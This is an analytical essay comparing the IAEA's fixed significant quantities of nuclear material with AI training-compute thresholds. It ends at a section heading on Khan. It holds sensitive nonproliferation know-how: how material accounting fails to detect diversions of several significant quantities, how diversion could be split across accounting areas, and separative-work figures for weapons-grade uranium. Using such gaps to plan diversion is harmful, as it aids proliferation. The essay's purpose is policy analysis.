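# Fixed Nuclear Material Thresholds and Drifting AI Compute Thresholds

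## What a quantity threshold is meant to do

A quantity threshold is a rule that attaches a consequence to an amount of some input. Above that amount, a duty begins, a ban applies, or an inspector must be able to notice it. Nuclear safeguards set thresholds in kilograms of plutonium and uranium, and several AI laws set them in the number of calculations a developer uses to build a model.

Governments want to prevent nuclear explosions and AI models that help someone cause harm on a similar scale or escape human control. Measuring the amount of nuclear material or computing power lets them act before these outcomes occur. This works as long as the amount remains linked to the outcome.

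### Fissile material and the agency that counts it

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, whose nuclei split when struck by neutrons of any energy, including slow ones. The two most important fissile materials are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is not fissile. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Uranium that is at least 20% uranium-235 by weight is called highly enriched uranium (HEU), and enriched uranium below 20% is called low-enriched. Plutonium barely occurs in nature. Reactors produce it when uranium-238 captures neutrons, and it must then be separated from the spent fuel, or reprocessed, before it can be used.

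The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not turn civil nuclear material into weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept the agency's safeguards: material accounts, inspections, seals, surveillance and sampling. The *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) describes the purpose of safeguards as verifying those promises and deterring violations through the risk of early detection, and adds that absolute assurance is impossible.

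The agency defines a significant quantity (SQ) as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which it cannot rule out the possibility of making a nuclear explosive. For plutonium, that is 8 kg. The SQ determines how large a loss inspectors must be able to detect. It does not determine whether safeguards apply, since a state with a comprehensive agreement must place all the material in its peaceful nuclear activities under them, with small exemptions.

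### Training a model and running it

The AI models these laws address are very large collections of numbers called parameters. Developers train a model by exposing it to data and adjusting its parameters to improve its outputs. The first stage, pre-training, uses the most computing power and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 experts. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular uses. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a question, is called inference.

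The unit of account is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation on a computer. Training compute is the total number of such operations that go into a model. It is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers state in operations per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, work through an example: one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its full rated speed. At that pace 10^26 operations, the higher of the two figures common in AI law, would keep roughly 10,000 such chips busy for a year. (Real chips fall well short of their rated speed, so a developer would need more.)

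Two developers can use the same amount of compute and get models of very different quality. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a given amount of training compute yields, and it improves as researchers find better methods and data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5 but scores higher on a range of tests. As efficiency rises, required compute falls, meaning the training compute needed to reach a stated capability with the methods available at a given date.

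### Why regulators count an input

A government that waited for a nuclear weapon to appear, or even for clear signs of one, would have almost no time to respond. The IAEA estimates that a state with plutonium or HEU already in metal form could turn it into finished weapon components in 7 to 10 days, assuming the facilities are ready and the rest of the device is built and tested. An agency that wants months of warning has to monitor the material at earlier stages.

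*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) makes a comparable case for AI, arguing that restraint is much easier before a model is trained than after. A leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a handful to run. Once it exists, anyone who holds it can copy it, and a state that deletes it may be unable to prove to a rival that no copies remain.

Counting also means inspectors don't have to judge motives. When the IAEA maps the routes by which a state could obtain weapons material, it considers what is technically plausible, not what the state intends. That matters for inputs with many legitimate uses, such as uranium and AI chips.

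The count is a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for the danger a rule is meant to address. Regulators often use proxies. Heim and Koessler give the example of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks they pose to society. A platform with 44 million users can also be harmful, but regulators use the threshold to decide where to look first.

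A good proxy has to be measurable. Operators can weigh and analyse nuclear material, and AI developers can calculate training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data, or infer it from how long the chips ran. The regulator also needs the figure in advance. Developers plan carefully before spending tens of millions of dollars on a training run and know roughly how much compute it will use, but nobody can test the capabilities of a model that does not exist yet. Outsiders must also be able to check the figure. IAEA inspectors compare an operator's books with the material physically in the plant. A company that rents chips to AI developers could confirm how much compute they used without seeing their data or model designs.

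A quantity threshold is of little use unless the quantity tracks the danger, and training compute does this less well than nuclear material. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute tends to lower a model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly it predicts unseen text after the first stage of training. Lower loss tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. All of these relationships are imprecise. Capabilities can jump while loss declines smoothly, and the harm that a capable model does depends on who uses it and how well society can cope. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, a 2024 paper, similarly concludes that capability is an imperfect proxy for risk and that compute is a more indirect one.

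Proxies closer to the danger are better but harder to measure. Pretraining loss is one step closer than compute, and Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, considers using it to pace AI development in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. But pretraining loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which a model learns skills such as writing code and solving science problems. Counting operations has a related weakness. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* notes that pretraining made up 90–99% of training compute when the EU drafted its AI Act, and that more of it fairly reliably meant a stronger model. Developers now get much of their improvement from other methods, so pretraining compute indicates a model's strength less reliably.

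For these reasons Heim and Koessler would use compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, and would base the choice of safety measures mostly on later tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* likewise rejects compute as the test of whether a risky activity may go ahead. This seems right, but the filter still has to catch dangerous models, because a model below the threshold may never be examined.

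Heim and Koessler also say compute is hard to game, since a developer who cuts it to avoid a rule ends up with a weaker model. This holds only if methods stay the same. They class efficiency gains as ordinary progress rather than evasion. That is fair to developers, but it does not help the regulator, because a dangerous model below the threshold is equally dangerous whether its developer was evading the law or had found a better method.

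### Three amounts that are easy to confuse

Discussions of thresholds tend to run together three quantities:

- The *required amount* is the least with which someone could do the harm.
- The *written amount* is the figure in the rule.
- The *unobserved amount* is what an actor could gather without anyone noticing.

Readers often take the written amount for the required amount because the written amount is the only one they can look up. Journalists and even specialists describe the SQ as the minimum for a bomb, a reading that Moore (2025) sets out to correct in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*. The figure 10^26 is easily misread in the same way, as a point at which models are known to become dangerous. Heim and Koessler stress how uncertain the risk is at any given level of compute, so a low threshold will catch harmless models and a high one will miss dangerous ones.

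The unobserved amount gets the least attention. In a nuclear plant it is never quite zero, because some material sticks in pipes and filters, where it is hard to measure, and the accounts do not balance exactly. A state might exploit this by taking small fractions over many months instead of a whole SQ at once, and the IAEA plans for both. For AI, the unobserved amount depends on smuggled chips, military data centres closed to inspectors, and chip clusters too small to track.

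A hypothetical example shows why the distinction matters. Suppose an industrial powder can be turned into a dangerous gas, and the known recipe takes 100 kg of powder. The government requires a licence for anyone who buys more than 80 kg, which leaves a margin. Sellers keep records that identify any buyer whose purchases total more than 30 kg, but nobody can tell who holds smaller amounts. Chemists then improve the recipe, and the amount of powder needed halves every year.

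| Year | Required amount | Written amount | Unobserved amount | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 kg | 80 kg | 30 kg | Anyone able to make the gas needs a licence |
| 1 | 50 kg | 80 kg | 30 kg | A buyer of 60 kg can make it without a licence, but the records show the purchase |
| 2 | 25 kg | 80 kg | 30 kg | A buyer of 28 kg can make it, and the records show nothing |

Neither the law nor the powder has changed in those two years. In year 1 the legislature can repair the rule by lowering the threshold from 80 kg to 40. In year 2 lowering the threshold no longer works. If lawmakers set it at 20 kg, honest buyers would apply for licences, but officials could not identify buyers who didn't unless they extended the records to far smaller sales. That would cost more and intrude more on people who only want the powder for its ordinary use.

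Barnett separates the same two problems for AI. If developers can train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold allows, lawmakers must lower the threshold. If they can train it on clusters that nobody monitors, a lower threshold is not enough, and monitoring has to reach smaller and smaller groups of chips.

Nuclear thresholds largely avoid this drift. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on the designer's skill, but physics keeps it within a fairly narrow range. If the IAEA chose its figure badly, the error stays about the same every year, whereas a compute threshold can be well chosen when it becomes law and badly wrong a few years later. Some of that drift is already visible. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that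 year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

### A threshold needs something to enforce it

A threshold determines when a rule applies, but it doesn't give anyone the power to enforce it. That power often comes from a chokepoint, a scarce input with few suppliers or holders, which a government can use to control a technology.

The nuclear chokepoint is partly the material, which is hard to make, and partly the specialised equipment for making it. In 1971 a group of supplier states, later known as the Zangger Committee, began drawing up a "trigger list" of materials and equipment. Its members export the listed items to a state without nuclear weapons only if IAEA safeguards cover the nuclear material involved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose guidelines date from 1978, keeps a similar list and a second one for goods with both nuclear and ordinary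 industrial uses. These controls apply long before a buyer holds a significant quantity of nuclear material.

For AI, the scarce input is advanced chips. Barnett notes that a few factories make virtually all of them, and those factories depend on a handful of suppliers for high-bandwidth memory and for the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Most of the world's AI computing power also sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to find.

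A legal compute threshold and oversight of chips can each exist without the other. A legislature that sets a threshold of 10^25 FLOP but cannot track who owns chips depends on developers to report themselves. Self-reporting may be good enough for large companies with reputations to protect, but it is no use against a secret program. A government that controls the sale of chips has leverage even if no law sets a threshold. Barnett's plan for restraining AI development needs both, and it works only if advanced models require large, monitored clusters and no model trainable below the threshold is dangerous.

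Better algorithms weaken both conditions. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and says this kind of control would probably become infeasible in the extreme case where someone could train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls falling compute requirements the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through its hardware. The problem would remain even if the chip industry stayed as concentrated as it is now, because a chokepoint restrains only those who need more compute than they can get without going through it.

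## How the IAEA set its significant quantities, and why they are disputed

The 8 kg figure for plutonium is one of a few values that the IAEA has used since the late 1970s. The IAEA glossary describes these as amounts for which "the possibility of manufacturing a nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded", which does not imply that 7 kg of plutonium is too little to make one.

| Material | SQ | Class |
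|---|---|---|
| Plutonium (less than 80% plutonium-238) | 8 kg of plutonium | Direct use |
| Uranium-233 | 8 kg of uranium-233 | Direct use |
| HEU (20% uranium-235 or more) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | Direct use |
| Uranium below 20% uranium-235 | 75 kg of uranium-235 | Indirect use |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | Indirect use |
| Depleted uranium | 20 tonnes | Indirect use |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | Indirect use |

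Direct-use material can go into a weapon without further enrichment and without time in a reactor. Indirect-use material needs one or the other. (Uranium-233 does not occur in nature; reactors make it from thorium. Depleted uranium is mostly what enrichment plants leave behind.)

The figures for enriched uranium count only the uranium-235, so the total weight of an SQ depends on the enrichment level. An SQ containing 25 kg of uranium-235 weighs about 28 kg at 90% enrichment and 125 kg at 20%.

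An SQ is larger than a critical mass, which is the smallest amount of a material that can sustain a chain reaction. It is larger because it includes what a manufacturer would unavoidably lose while converting the material to metal and making the parts. That loss depends on the manufacturer's skill and equipment, so an SQ reflects an assumption about the manufacturer as well as the physics of the material.

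### Where the figures came from

The IAEA (1983) traced the direct-use figures to an October 1967 United Nations report on the effects of nuclear weapons. That report gave "threshold amounts", roughly the amount of material needed for one explosive device, including losses. These were 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium and 8 kg of uranium-233.

The threshold amounts applied to very pure material, meaning plutonium with more than 95% plutonium-239 and uranium with more than 90–95% uranium-235. The IAEA kept the numbers but applied them to a much wider range of material. The 25 kg figure now covers all uranium enriched to 20% or more, counting only the uranium-235, and the 8 kg figure covers nearly all plutonium, including the mixed isotopes in spent reactor fuel. This made the rules simpler, but each number now covers materials that a weapon-maker would not regard as equivalent.

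The IAEA needed numerical values because its legal texts had none. The model agreement for states in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the agency's board approved in the early 1970s, sets the objective of safeguards as the timely detection of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but does not define "significant" or "timely". The agency's Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside experts, recommended values for both, and the agency presented its goals to the board in its safeguards report for 1977.

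In a 1983 booklet, the IAEA called these numbers provisional and explained that they "cannot be deduced from physical or technical axioms", because the choice also depends on policy. The same applies to the agency's target detection probability of 90–95% and its accepted false alarm rate of under 5%.

### What inspectors do with an SQ

An SQ is a planning goal for inspections, not a legal limit. A state that diverted 2 kg of plutonium to a weapons program would break its agreement, as would a state that diverted 20 kg. The glossary that lists the values disclaims any legal status, and the 1983 booklet describes the detection goals as guidelines that the agency uses to derive a target for each plant.

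That target has two parts. The quantity component covers the work inspectors must do to conclude that nobody diverted an SQ or more over an accounting period, which is usually a year. The timeliness component covers the more frequent checks they need to conclude that nobody diverted an SQ all at once. Heinonen (2017), a former head of IAEA safeguards, notes that the agency gives more weight to the quantity component in its overall evaluation.

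The size of the SQ affects how many items inspectors must test. Suppose a store holds 200 identical cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, so that one SQ is four cans. A state might empty four cans and refill them with something harmless. If inspectors pick cans at random and their instruments always recognise a fake, they must test 87 cans to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four. If the SQ were 4 kg, they would be looking for two fakes and would have to test 137 cans for the same chance.

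At many sites, inspectors can detect losses much smaller than one SQ. Reactor fuel comes in assemblies, which inspectors count with the goal of noticing if even one is missing. According to the 1983 booklet, an assembly in a typical research reactor contains no more than 400 grams of HEU, a small fraction of the 25 kg SQ. An assembly in an ordinary power reactor holds at most about half an SQ of plutonium.

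The IAEA's timeliness goals start from its estimates of how long a prepared state would need to turn each material into metal weapon components. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) gives the corresponding goals.

| Material | Estimated conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or HEU as metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
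| Plutonium or HEU in fresh compounds or mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium or HEU in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium below 20%, and thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The advisory group asked only that detection time be of the same order of magnitude as conversion time, and the IAEA interpreted this as allowing a factor of up to three. A state that seized plutonium metal just after an inspection could therefore finish weapon components in 7 to 10 days, about three weeks before the next monthly inspection. The agency knew this, but a full inventory may require a plant operator to stop production and clean out the equipment, and the inventory itself can take longer than 7 to 10 days.

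Unlike the SQs, these goals also vary with how much the agency trusts a state. The IAEA may lengthen them if a state has accepted the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, and the agency has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities there. It now also draws up a separate safeguards approach for each state. Minimum goals for quantity and timeliness still applied in 2017, according to Heinonen's paper for the American think tank FDD (2017), but the agency's annual safeguards report no longer showed whether inspectors had met them. That makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the system meets its own goals.

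### When the measurement error is larger than the SQ

Inspectors cannot count items in plants that handle material as liquid, powder or gas. They have to compare what went in with what came out and what remains, and every measurement has some error.

If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an uncertainty of 1%, its account is uncertain by 80 kg, or ten SQs, even when no plutonium is missing. A loss of one SQ would be a tenth the size of that uncertainty.

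Inspectors who have to decide when to raise an alarm are in a worse position than that ratio suggests. If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 80 kg, the alarm must sit 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg, to keep false alarms down to 5% of honest years. For a real loss to set it off 95% of the time, the loss must be larger than this by another 1.645 standard deviations. The general formula is

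E = 3.29 × σ × A

where E is the smallest loss that accounting can reliably detect, σ is the relative uncertainty and A is the amount of plutonium handled between inventories. For the plant in the example, E is 263 kg, or about 33 SQs. A state that took exactly one SQ would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% if it took nothing.

Published figures for a real plant are almost the same. Japan designed its Rokkasho reprocessing plant to handle 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, and one SQ is about 0.1% of the plutonium in that fuel. In 1990 Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology applied the formula to Rokkasho, which was still being planned, assuming an uncertainty of 1% and one inventory a year. Lyman reports that Miller got 246 kg, more than 30 SQs.

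Taking inventory more often makes smaller losses detectable, but not a loss as small as one SQ. According to the 1983 booklet, four inventories a year is the practical maximum. In the example, each would then cover 2,000 kg, and the smallest detectable loss would be about 66 kg, which is still about eight SQs. To detect the loss of one SQ with a single annual inventory, the operator would need to measure plutonium to within about 0.03%.

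For a time, the IAEA set an easier target for large plants, the "accountancy verification goal", based on what instruments could detect. It had dropped the term from its criteria by 1991. Lyman acknowledges that some people saw this as a tightening of standards, but suspects that dropping it hid how poorly the accounts performed.

Some of the discrepancies at working plants have been large:

- At a fuel fabrication plant in Tokai, Japan, the unexplained difference had reached about 69 kg of plutonium by 1994. Most of it was probably powder stuck inside the equipment, but the operator could measure that powder only to within about 15%, which is more than an SQ on 69 kg. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment and reported in 1996 that the difference was below 10 kg.
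- At Tokai's reprocessing plant, Japan disclosed in 2003 that measured plutonium since 1977 fell 206 kg short of the estimated amount received, or about 25 SQs. A few months later it attributed 147 kg of this to waste and radioactive decay, which left 59 kg.
- At Sellafield in Britain, an audit published in 2005 found 29.6 kg of plutonium unaccounted for, between three and four SQs. The operator said this did not mean that anything had left the site.

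These cases show how long a discrepancy of several SQs can persist without anyone being able to say whether material is actually missing. None of them is evidence of diversion.

An accidental leak discovered in 2005 at Sellafield's Thorp plant provided a better test. A pipe had been leaking for months into a sealed part of the building, beside one of the tanks where operators measure incoming material. The liquid contained about 190 kg of plutonium, nearly 24 SQs. Staff noticed an anomaly in the accounts eight months after the leak began, before any of the plant's safety instruments gave a warning, and confirmed the cause a month later. But Euratom, the European body responsible for safeguards there, was supposed to be able to detect the loss of one SQ within a month.

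Accounting is not the only protection. Inspectors also use cameras and seals, and at some large plants they are present all the time. A state that wanted plutonium from Thorp would have had to get it out of the building as well as out of the books. The difficulty is that the IAEA could put a number only on the accounting. In 1983 it had no method for calculating how much the cameras and seals added, and so none for the overall chance of detection. (Outsiders struggle to verify an AI developer's compute figures too, though for different reasons.)

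The agency is more lenient with plants that process low-enriched uranium, where it has sometimes set a goal as high as five SQs. It argues that a diverter would still have to enrich the uranium or irradiate it in a reactor, which would give inspectors another chance to notice.

### Are the figures too high?

Cochran and Paine, both at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, argued in *The Amount of Plutonium and Highly-Enriched Uranium Needed* (1995) that a state could make a weapon with far less material than the IAEA assumed when it set the SQs. Cochran repeated the argument in *Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear Safeguards* (1998) and called the direct-use values "technically indefensible".

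Much of the disagreement is about how much skill to assume in the weapon's designers. The advisory group had in mind a state building its first weapon. In its booklet, the IAEA conceded that the established nuclear powers could build one with significantly less material, but set this aside as a special case. Cochran replied that American designers already had the relevant knowledge by the early 1950s and that it had since spread. Safeguards also apply to countries such as Japan, Germany and South Korea, whose nuclear industries are among the most advanced in the world, so a figure suited to a beginner is a strange choice for them.

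Cochran also thought the allowance for losses was too generous, because modern manufacturing wastes less than the plutonium figure implies and a state can recover much of what it does lose. More fundamentally, Cochran objected to adding expected losses at all, since this raises the SQ. A cautious inspector would set the SQ below the minimum needed for a weapon, because a state can take a little material from each of several places.

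That last point matters because inspectors apply the goal to one accounting area at a time. A state could in principle divert less than an SQ from each area and still collect enough for a weapon. The agency answered in 1983 that such a scheme would need many plants and many people to cooperate, with a high risk of exposure, and that guarding against it would take inspections more intrusive than governments would tolerate. That answer is reasonable for a large conspiracy but less convincing for diversion from two or three areas in a single plant.

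The main defence of the SQs is that they are a guide for spreading a limited number of inspectors over many sites, and were never meant as minimum weapon quantities. Moore points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure, because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. Moore estimates that the IAEA would have to inspect about twice as often if it did the same, and member states already give it too little money, so any change to an SQ becomes a dispute about budgets.

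It is also unclear how much a lower figure would achieve. In the plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, halving the SQ would turn an uncertainty of ten SQs into one of twenty without making the measurements more accurate. At a reactor, inspectors who count assemblies already look for a single missing one, so a lower SQ would change little there. The change would matter most at stores like the one with 200 cans and at small processing plants where inspectors can only just meet the present goal.

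I think Cochran and Paine are right about the physics and the IAEA is right about the purpose of its significant quantities. But the agency's supporters rarely mention that if 8 kg is only a planning value, finding that nobody diverted 8 kg does not show that nobody diverted enough for a weapon. Moore accepts something close to this. He writes that if a state could divert enough for a weapon without detection at the current values, the system has an arguable "hole", and governments should keep asking whether they can tolerate it.

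### The line at 20%

The division between high- and low-enriched uranium raises the same problem more sharply. The safeguards goals change abruptly at 20% enrichment, although no nuclear property does.

Suppose a company stores 300 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75%, which contains about 59 kg of uranium-235. Below 20% enrichment, one SQ is 75 kg of uranium-235, so the company holds about four-fifths of an SQ and the detection goal is one year. At 20%, the same 300 kg would contain 60 kg of uranium-235. One SQ would then be 25 kg, so the company would hold 2.4 SQs, and the detection goal would be one month if the fuel were fresh. Less than 1 kg of additional uranium-235 would triple the number of SQs and cut the time allowed for detection by a factor of twelve.

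Another IAEA unit, the "effective kilogram", avoids the jump. For uranium enriched to 1% or more, it is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment. The store contains 11.7 effective kilograms at 19.75% and 12 at 20%. The agency's model agreement uses this unit to cap routine inspection at a plant, but the detection goals depend on the SQ.

For decades the abrupt change in classification at 20% enrichment mattered little, because most power reactors run on uranium enriched to no more than about 5%. It matters more now because several companies want to fuel new reactors with high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which is enriched to between 5% and 20%, often just below 20%. A 2024 paper in *Science* argued that HALEU poses a greater weapons risk than its classification implies and that governments should reconsider the limit. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*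 in November 2025, Edwin Lyman, a co-author of the paper, cited a declassified cable that he said reinforced the concern.

Moore replied the following month, praising Lyman's article and not defending the 20% line. He objected that Lyman had described an SQ as roughly the material for one Nagasaki-type bomb, which makes a planning value sound like a recipe. The correction is fair, but it does not answer Lyman's question about HALEU.

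The usual argument for treating uranium below 20% enrichment more leniently is that a diverter would still have to enrich it, which takes time and may be noticed. The IAEA makes this argument about low-enriched uranium plants. It is strong for natural uranium but weakens as enrichment rises, because most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 20%. Yet the same 75 kg significant quantity applies to both ordinary reactor fuel at 4% and HALEU at 19.75%.

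The 20% line would be harder to move than an SQ. It is defined in the Model Additional Protocol, the text on which states base their own protocols with the agency, whereas the SQs are working values. An intermediate class, say from 10% to 20%, with its own SQ and a shorter detection goal, would remove most of the abrupt change at 20% without altering the legal definition. It would also cost more, and reactor companies that chose 19.75% because the rules are easier below 20% would have reason to object.

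### What physics fixes and what the agency chose

Physical laws determine which isotopes can sustain a chain reaction and how much of each is needed under given conditions. The material also stays dangerous for a very long time. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,000 years, so a kilogram in the accounts today will still be almost a kilogram decades from now.

Physics alone does not determine which materials have an SQ. In 1999 the IAEA extended its monitoring to neptunium and americium, two elements that form in reactors and might be usable in a nuclear explosive. Neither counts as "special fissionable material" under the agency's statute, and neither has an SQ in the glossary's table. Under a separate scheme with the states concerned, the IAEA collects information on separated americium, monitors separated neptunium, and checks that plants able to separate them are running as declared.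 The board could add either element to the statutory category, but the addition would apply to a state with an existing safeguards agreement only if that state accepted it.

The rest depends on judgments about how skilled a weapon-maker to assume, how much material the process wastes, and how large a risk of missing a diversion to tolerate. Cochran's account of the 1950s suggests that the amount a weapon requires once fell as designers learned to use less. But it can only fall so far, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of plutonium, however skilled the designer.

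The SQs have changed less than the physics requires. The main values in the 2022 glossary are the same as those in the 1983 booklet, where the IAEA called them provisional. Over the same period, the agency changed its estimate of the time needed to convert low-enriched uranium from about a year to 3–12 months, and its goal for detecting a loss of separated plutonium from two or three weeks to a month. Nuclear properties explain why the IAEA has been able to keep the 8 kg value for so long, but not why it chose 8 kg rather than 4 kg. The cost of inspections is probably a large part of why it has not changed the value.

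## Why weapons material became easier to make while the amount needed stayed the same

In 1945 the United States enriched uranium at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, in a plant that had 44 acres under one roof and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, a few engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a plant that would fit in a high-school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator, and enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The amount of uranium in a bomb accounts for little of this difference. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces the comparison from R. Scott Kemp, a former US State Department adviser.

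The nuclear counterpart of algorithmic efficiency is therefore enrichment technology, not the SQ. A better enrichment plant produces more HEU per kilowatt-hour and per square metre of floor space. The SQ measures the plant's output, unlike training compute, which is an input to a model.

### Separative work

Uranium-235 and uranium-238 are chemically identical and differ in mass by only about 1%, so they are hard to separate. Separative work, counted in separative work units (SWU), is the standard measure of how much separation a task requires. It depends on the share of uranium-235 in the starting material, the product and the waste, not on how much electricity a plant uses.

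Producing a kilogram of uranium enriched to 93% takes 202 SWU, according to Holdren's *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a 2026 explainer for Harvard's Belfer Center. An SQ at that enrichment weighs about 27 kg, so producing one takes roughly 5,400 SWU and 6.2 tonnes of natural uranium.

The work and natural uranium needed for an SQ are not entirely fixed by physics, because they also depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. Holdren assumes 0.3%. An operator who is short of uranium can extract more and leave only 0.2%, which by the same formula raises the work to about 6,400 SWU and cuts the natural uranium to 5 tonnes. For a given waste level, both amounts are the same whatever machine is used.

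Most of the work of enriching uranium to weapons grade comes in the early stages. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235 and 993 are uranium-238. To reach 5% uranium-235, the level of ordinary reactor fuel, a plant must remove about 860 of the uranium-238 atoms. To reach 93%, which is weapons grade, it must remove only about 130 more. Holdren calculates that enriching uranium to 5% takes 71% of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and enriching it to 60% takes 97%.

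Civil enrichment plants are sensitive because the work needed to fuel one large power reactor for a year, about 146,000 separative work units (SWU), is enough to make 27 significant quantities (SQs) of highly enriched uranium (HEU). A state's stockpile can also matter more than its centrifuges. Before the American strikes of June 2025, Iran held an estimated 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, which had already undergone nearly all the enrichment work needed to reach weapons grade.

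### What centrifuges changed

Gaseous diffusion, the method used at Oak Ridge, forces uranium gas through porous barriers, while centrifuges spin the gas. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment*, a reference page by the industry's trade body, says diffusion uses 2,400–2,500 kWh of electricity per separative work unit (SWU), the standard measure of enrichment effort, and centrifuges use 40–50. La Radioactivité's *The first enrichment process, a large consumer of electricity* gives 2,500 and 50, the fiftyfold saving in electricity usually cited.

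Other sources give smaller savings. Holdren estimates that modern centrifuges use 100–150 kWh per SWU, and Centrus Energy, an American enrichment company, advertises a 95% saving, or a twentyfold reduction. Some of these sources may count only the electricity used by the centrifuges, while others count the whole plant's. A fiftyfold reduction is a reasonable estimate, but the figures range from about 16-fold to 60-fold.

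| | Gaseous diffusion | Gas centrifuges |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per SWU | 2,400–2,500 kWh | 40–50 kWh (World Nuclear Association) or 100–150 kWh (Holdren) |
| Electricity for one SQ of HEU | 13–14 million kWh | 0.2–0.8 million kWh |
| Power demand in a 1960 American study | Hundreds, perhaps thousands, of megawatts | 4 megawatts for a small plant |

The electricity saved per SWU understates how much easier it became to hide a plant. Thirteen million kWh over a year is an average of only 1.5 megawatts, which plenty of factories use. But diffusion separates very little at each step, so a practical plant needed an enormous number of steps and was huge however little enriched uranium its owner wanted, whereas centrifuges work at small scale.

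Union Carbide, the company that ran Oak Ridge, wrote the 1960 study in the table for the US Atomic Energy Commission. It concluded that a small centrifuge plant would fit in a building of "modest dimensions" and be "difficult to detect, especially in an industrial country". The commission's staff thought centrifuges would also be easier to pursue in secret than a plutonium reactor, the other route to a bomb. The National Security Archive published the declassified text in *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012).

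If governments in 1950 had agreed to inspect every industrial site drawing more than 100 megawatts, their rule would have counted an input, as a compute threshold does. It would have caught the diffusion plants that Union Carbide had in mind but missed the 4-megawatt centrifuge plant. The SQ did not have this problem because it counts the material itself, and a given amount of HEU is equally dangerous whichever plant made it.

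Safeguards suffered from a related mistake. The IAEA's model agreement of the early 1970s gave inspectors few tools for finding undeclared plants. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton presumes that its drafters thought fissile material production was too large to hide. The discovery of Iraq's secret program in 1991 showed that they were wrong, and the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997. In 2016, Acton still considered small centrifuge plants almost certainly the agency's hardest technical problem.

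Efficiency alone doesn't explain how Iraq's program escaped notice, though. Its main enrichment method was an electromagnetic process from the 1940s that takes about ten times as much energy as diffusion. Inspectors missed the program because they were looking only where Iraq had told them to look. Iran's centrifuge program, which remained largely secret until 2002, is a better example of efficiency making enrichment easier to hide.

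### Laser enrichment

A third method uses lasers tuned to act on uranium-235 but not on uranium-238. Its developers have long promised smaller plants and lower energy use, but they have not built a commercial plant. The United States spent about $2 billion on an earlier version before abandoning it in 1999.

Laser enrichment is now closer to commercial use. Global Laser Enrichment applied for a US licence in August 2025 (gHale, 2026, *KY Uranium Enrichment Plant Gains License Approval*), and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) granted it on 30 November 2026. The NRC (2026) calls the project in Paducah, Kentucky, the world's first commercial laser enrichment plant. The plant would enrich uranium for fuel and recover usable uranium from old stockpiles of depleted uranium.

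The licence allows up to 6 million SWU a year, nearly half of what American reactor operators bought in 2025. But *NRC Licenses First New Laser Uranium Enrichment Plant in Nearly 15 Years* (Mercer, 2026) reports that production is not due until 2030 and that the company has not made a final investment decision. There is reason for caution, because the NRC licensed a laser plant of the same size in North Carolina in 2012 and nobody built it.

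Acton's account of the 2012 decision suggests that governments handle more efficient methods poorly. If a laser plant is smaller and uses less power than a centrifuge plant, a secret one may be harder to find. The NRC held that the executive branch was responsible for this question, but the executive branch ignored it. Among the bodies with detailed knowledge of the process, only the applicant, GE Hitachi, tried to assess the risk. Its assessment was reportedly seven pages long, including three pages of author biographies.

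### Secrecy, equipment lists and Khan

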